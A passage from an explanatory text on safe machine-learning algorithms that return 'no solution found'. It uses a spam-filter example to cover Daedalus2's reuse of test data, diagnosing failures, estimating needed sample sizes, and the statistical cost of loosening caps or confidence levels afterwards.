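Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps its test data from every round. The growing test set lets it certify smaller improvements. But old test data can now influence the candidate, because they help decide which policy runs next, and that policy generates new training data used to produce the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests that candidate partly on the same old test data. It also uses the test data to estimate which policy is best.

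Thomas and colleagues expect this influence to be small, and they accept it because their strict bound is very cautious. With that bound, Daedalus2 keeps the guarantee until the first policy change, but existing theory is of little help after that. Even if only the pass-or-fail results carried over to later rounds, the rule from Dwork and colleagues would allow an error of 2δ in the second round, 4δ in the third and 8δ in the fourth.

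In return, Daedalus2 scored between 0.7 and 0.86 out of 1 after 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, while a single run of the basic algorithm with a t-test or bootstrap averaged about 0.6. Better policies generate more relevant data, which gives tighter bounds for even better policies. An office with only old records to test on does not get this benefit.

### Finding out why the learner returned NSF

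An NSF can mean that no acceptable filter exists, that the margin is too small for the amount of data, that the search picked a poor candidate, or that the safety sample was unrepresentative by chance. The office can look for the cause in the candidate data, which it may reuse as often as it likes. If it looks in the safety data, it should replace them before the next test.

Suppose the office has 500 candidate messages. It can search on 250 of them and keep the other 250 as check messages, then go through these questions in order:

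1. **Is there any acceptable filter?** Search for the filter with the lowest harm rate, ignoring spam. If it hides 50 of the 250 check messages, its harm rate is 20%, and a 95% lower bound is about 15.8%. Probably no filter of this type meets the cap, and more data will not help. With several constraints, the office can also search for a filter that meets each one separately. If each is possible alone but no filter meets them all, the constraints conflict.
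2. **Is the margin too thin?** If the safest filter is under the cap, estimate its chance of passing with the earlier formula, Φ(Δ√n2/σ − z_{1−δ}). A 13% filter has only about a 38% chance with 500 safety messages. The office needs more messages or a safer type of filter.
3. **Was the candidate poor?** If the safest filter would probably pass, compare the candidate's harm rate on the messages used for the search with its rate on the check messages. A rise from 10% to 14% points to overfitting. The office can give the search more data or raise κ.
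4. **Was the sample unlucky?** If the candidate also looks safe on the check messages, the office can test the same filter on new messages. It should first make sure that the candidate and safety messages come from the same period and the same mix of senders.

Bad luck should be the last explanation a user considers, because an NSF is evidence that the margin is thin. By the formula for the chance of passing, a filter with a true rate of 10% fails a test on 400 safety messages about 4.6% of the time. A filter with a true rate of 13% fails about 68% of the time, so an NSF is about 15 times as likely.

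Current algorithms don't help the user decide what to do after they return no solution. UMass lists this as an open problem and suggests that an algorithm could report how much more data it expects to need or that the constraints conflict. No later algorithm appears to do either, and the 2025 methods for classifiers and language models return only NSF.

### Estimating how much more data to collect

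The office can estimate how many safety messages it needs by putting the candidate's observed margin and variance into the sample-size formula. If the filter hides 25 of 250 check messages, the margin is 5 points and σ is 0.3, so the formula gives 309 safety messages.

That figure is very uncertain because the harm rate estimated from 250 messages has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the true rate is one standard error higher than the estimate, the office needs about 930 messages, and if it is one standard error lower, about 130. An office that collects only 309 has a substantial chance of getting no solution again, so it should plan for 930 if labelling is cheap.

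The estimate is much worse if it comes from the messages that the search used, because the search favours filters that look safer than they are. In the earlier example, twenty filters all have a true harm rate of 14%. If their errors are independent, the one that looks best will hide only about 9.9% of 250 messages on average. It appears to need about 300 safety messages, but it really needs about 10,300. Check messages remove this bias, as long as the office doesn't use them to choose among many filters.

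### Loosening the requirement or keeping the old model

An office can raise the cap after an NSF without weakening the statistical guarantee, provided it keeps the same filter. Suppose the filter hid 10 of 100 safety messages, which gives an upper bound just over 15% and so an NSF. The bound doesn't depend on the cap, so the office can still be 95% confident that the true harm rate is at most about 15%, and the filter would pass with a cap of 16%. But if the office raises the cap whenever a filter fails, the cap is no longer a limit. If the office also searches for a new filter under the looser cap and tests it on the same messages, that counts as another try.

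Loosening δ afterwards is worse. If the office accepts δ = 10% after a filter fails the test at 5%, and would have gone to 20% if necessary, its true error limit is 20%, even if it reports a lower figure. Loosening δ also saves little data, since choosing 10% from the start would cut the messages needed from 309 to 237, while a 16% cap would cut them to 215.

Keeping the old model can also do harm, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If the current filter hides 18% of legitimate mail and the office receives 1,000 legitimate messages a month, keeping it hides about 80 more messages a month than the 10% filter would. An NSF result also doesn't show whether the rejected filter was an improvement. In the example above it probably was, because its upper bound of about 15% is below the current filter's 18%, provided that figure is accurate. An office with a poor baseline could therefore set two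 requirements in advance, the 15% cap and a weaker one that the new filter hide less legitimate mail than the current one. The 10% filter needs only about 121 messages to meet the weaker requirement.

In medicine, it can be safer to keep the current treatment while collecting more data. In the 2017 diabetes simulations by Thomas and colleagues, their algorithm needed three to six months of data to improve on the initial insulin policy, and the patient would stay on that policy in the meantime. The standard algorithm changed the policy every time and often caused low blood sugar, which Thomas and colleagues warn could triple five-year mortality.
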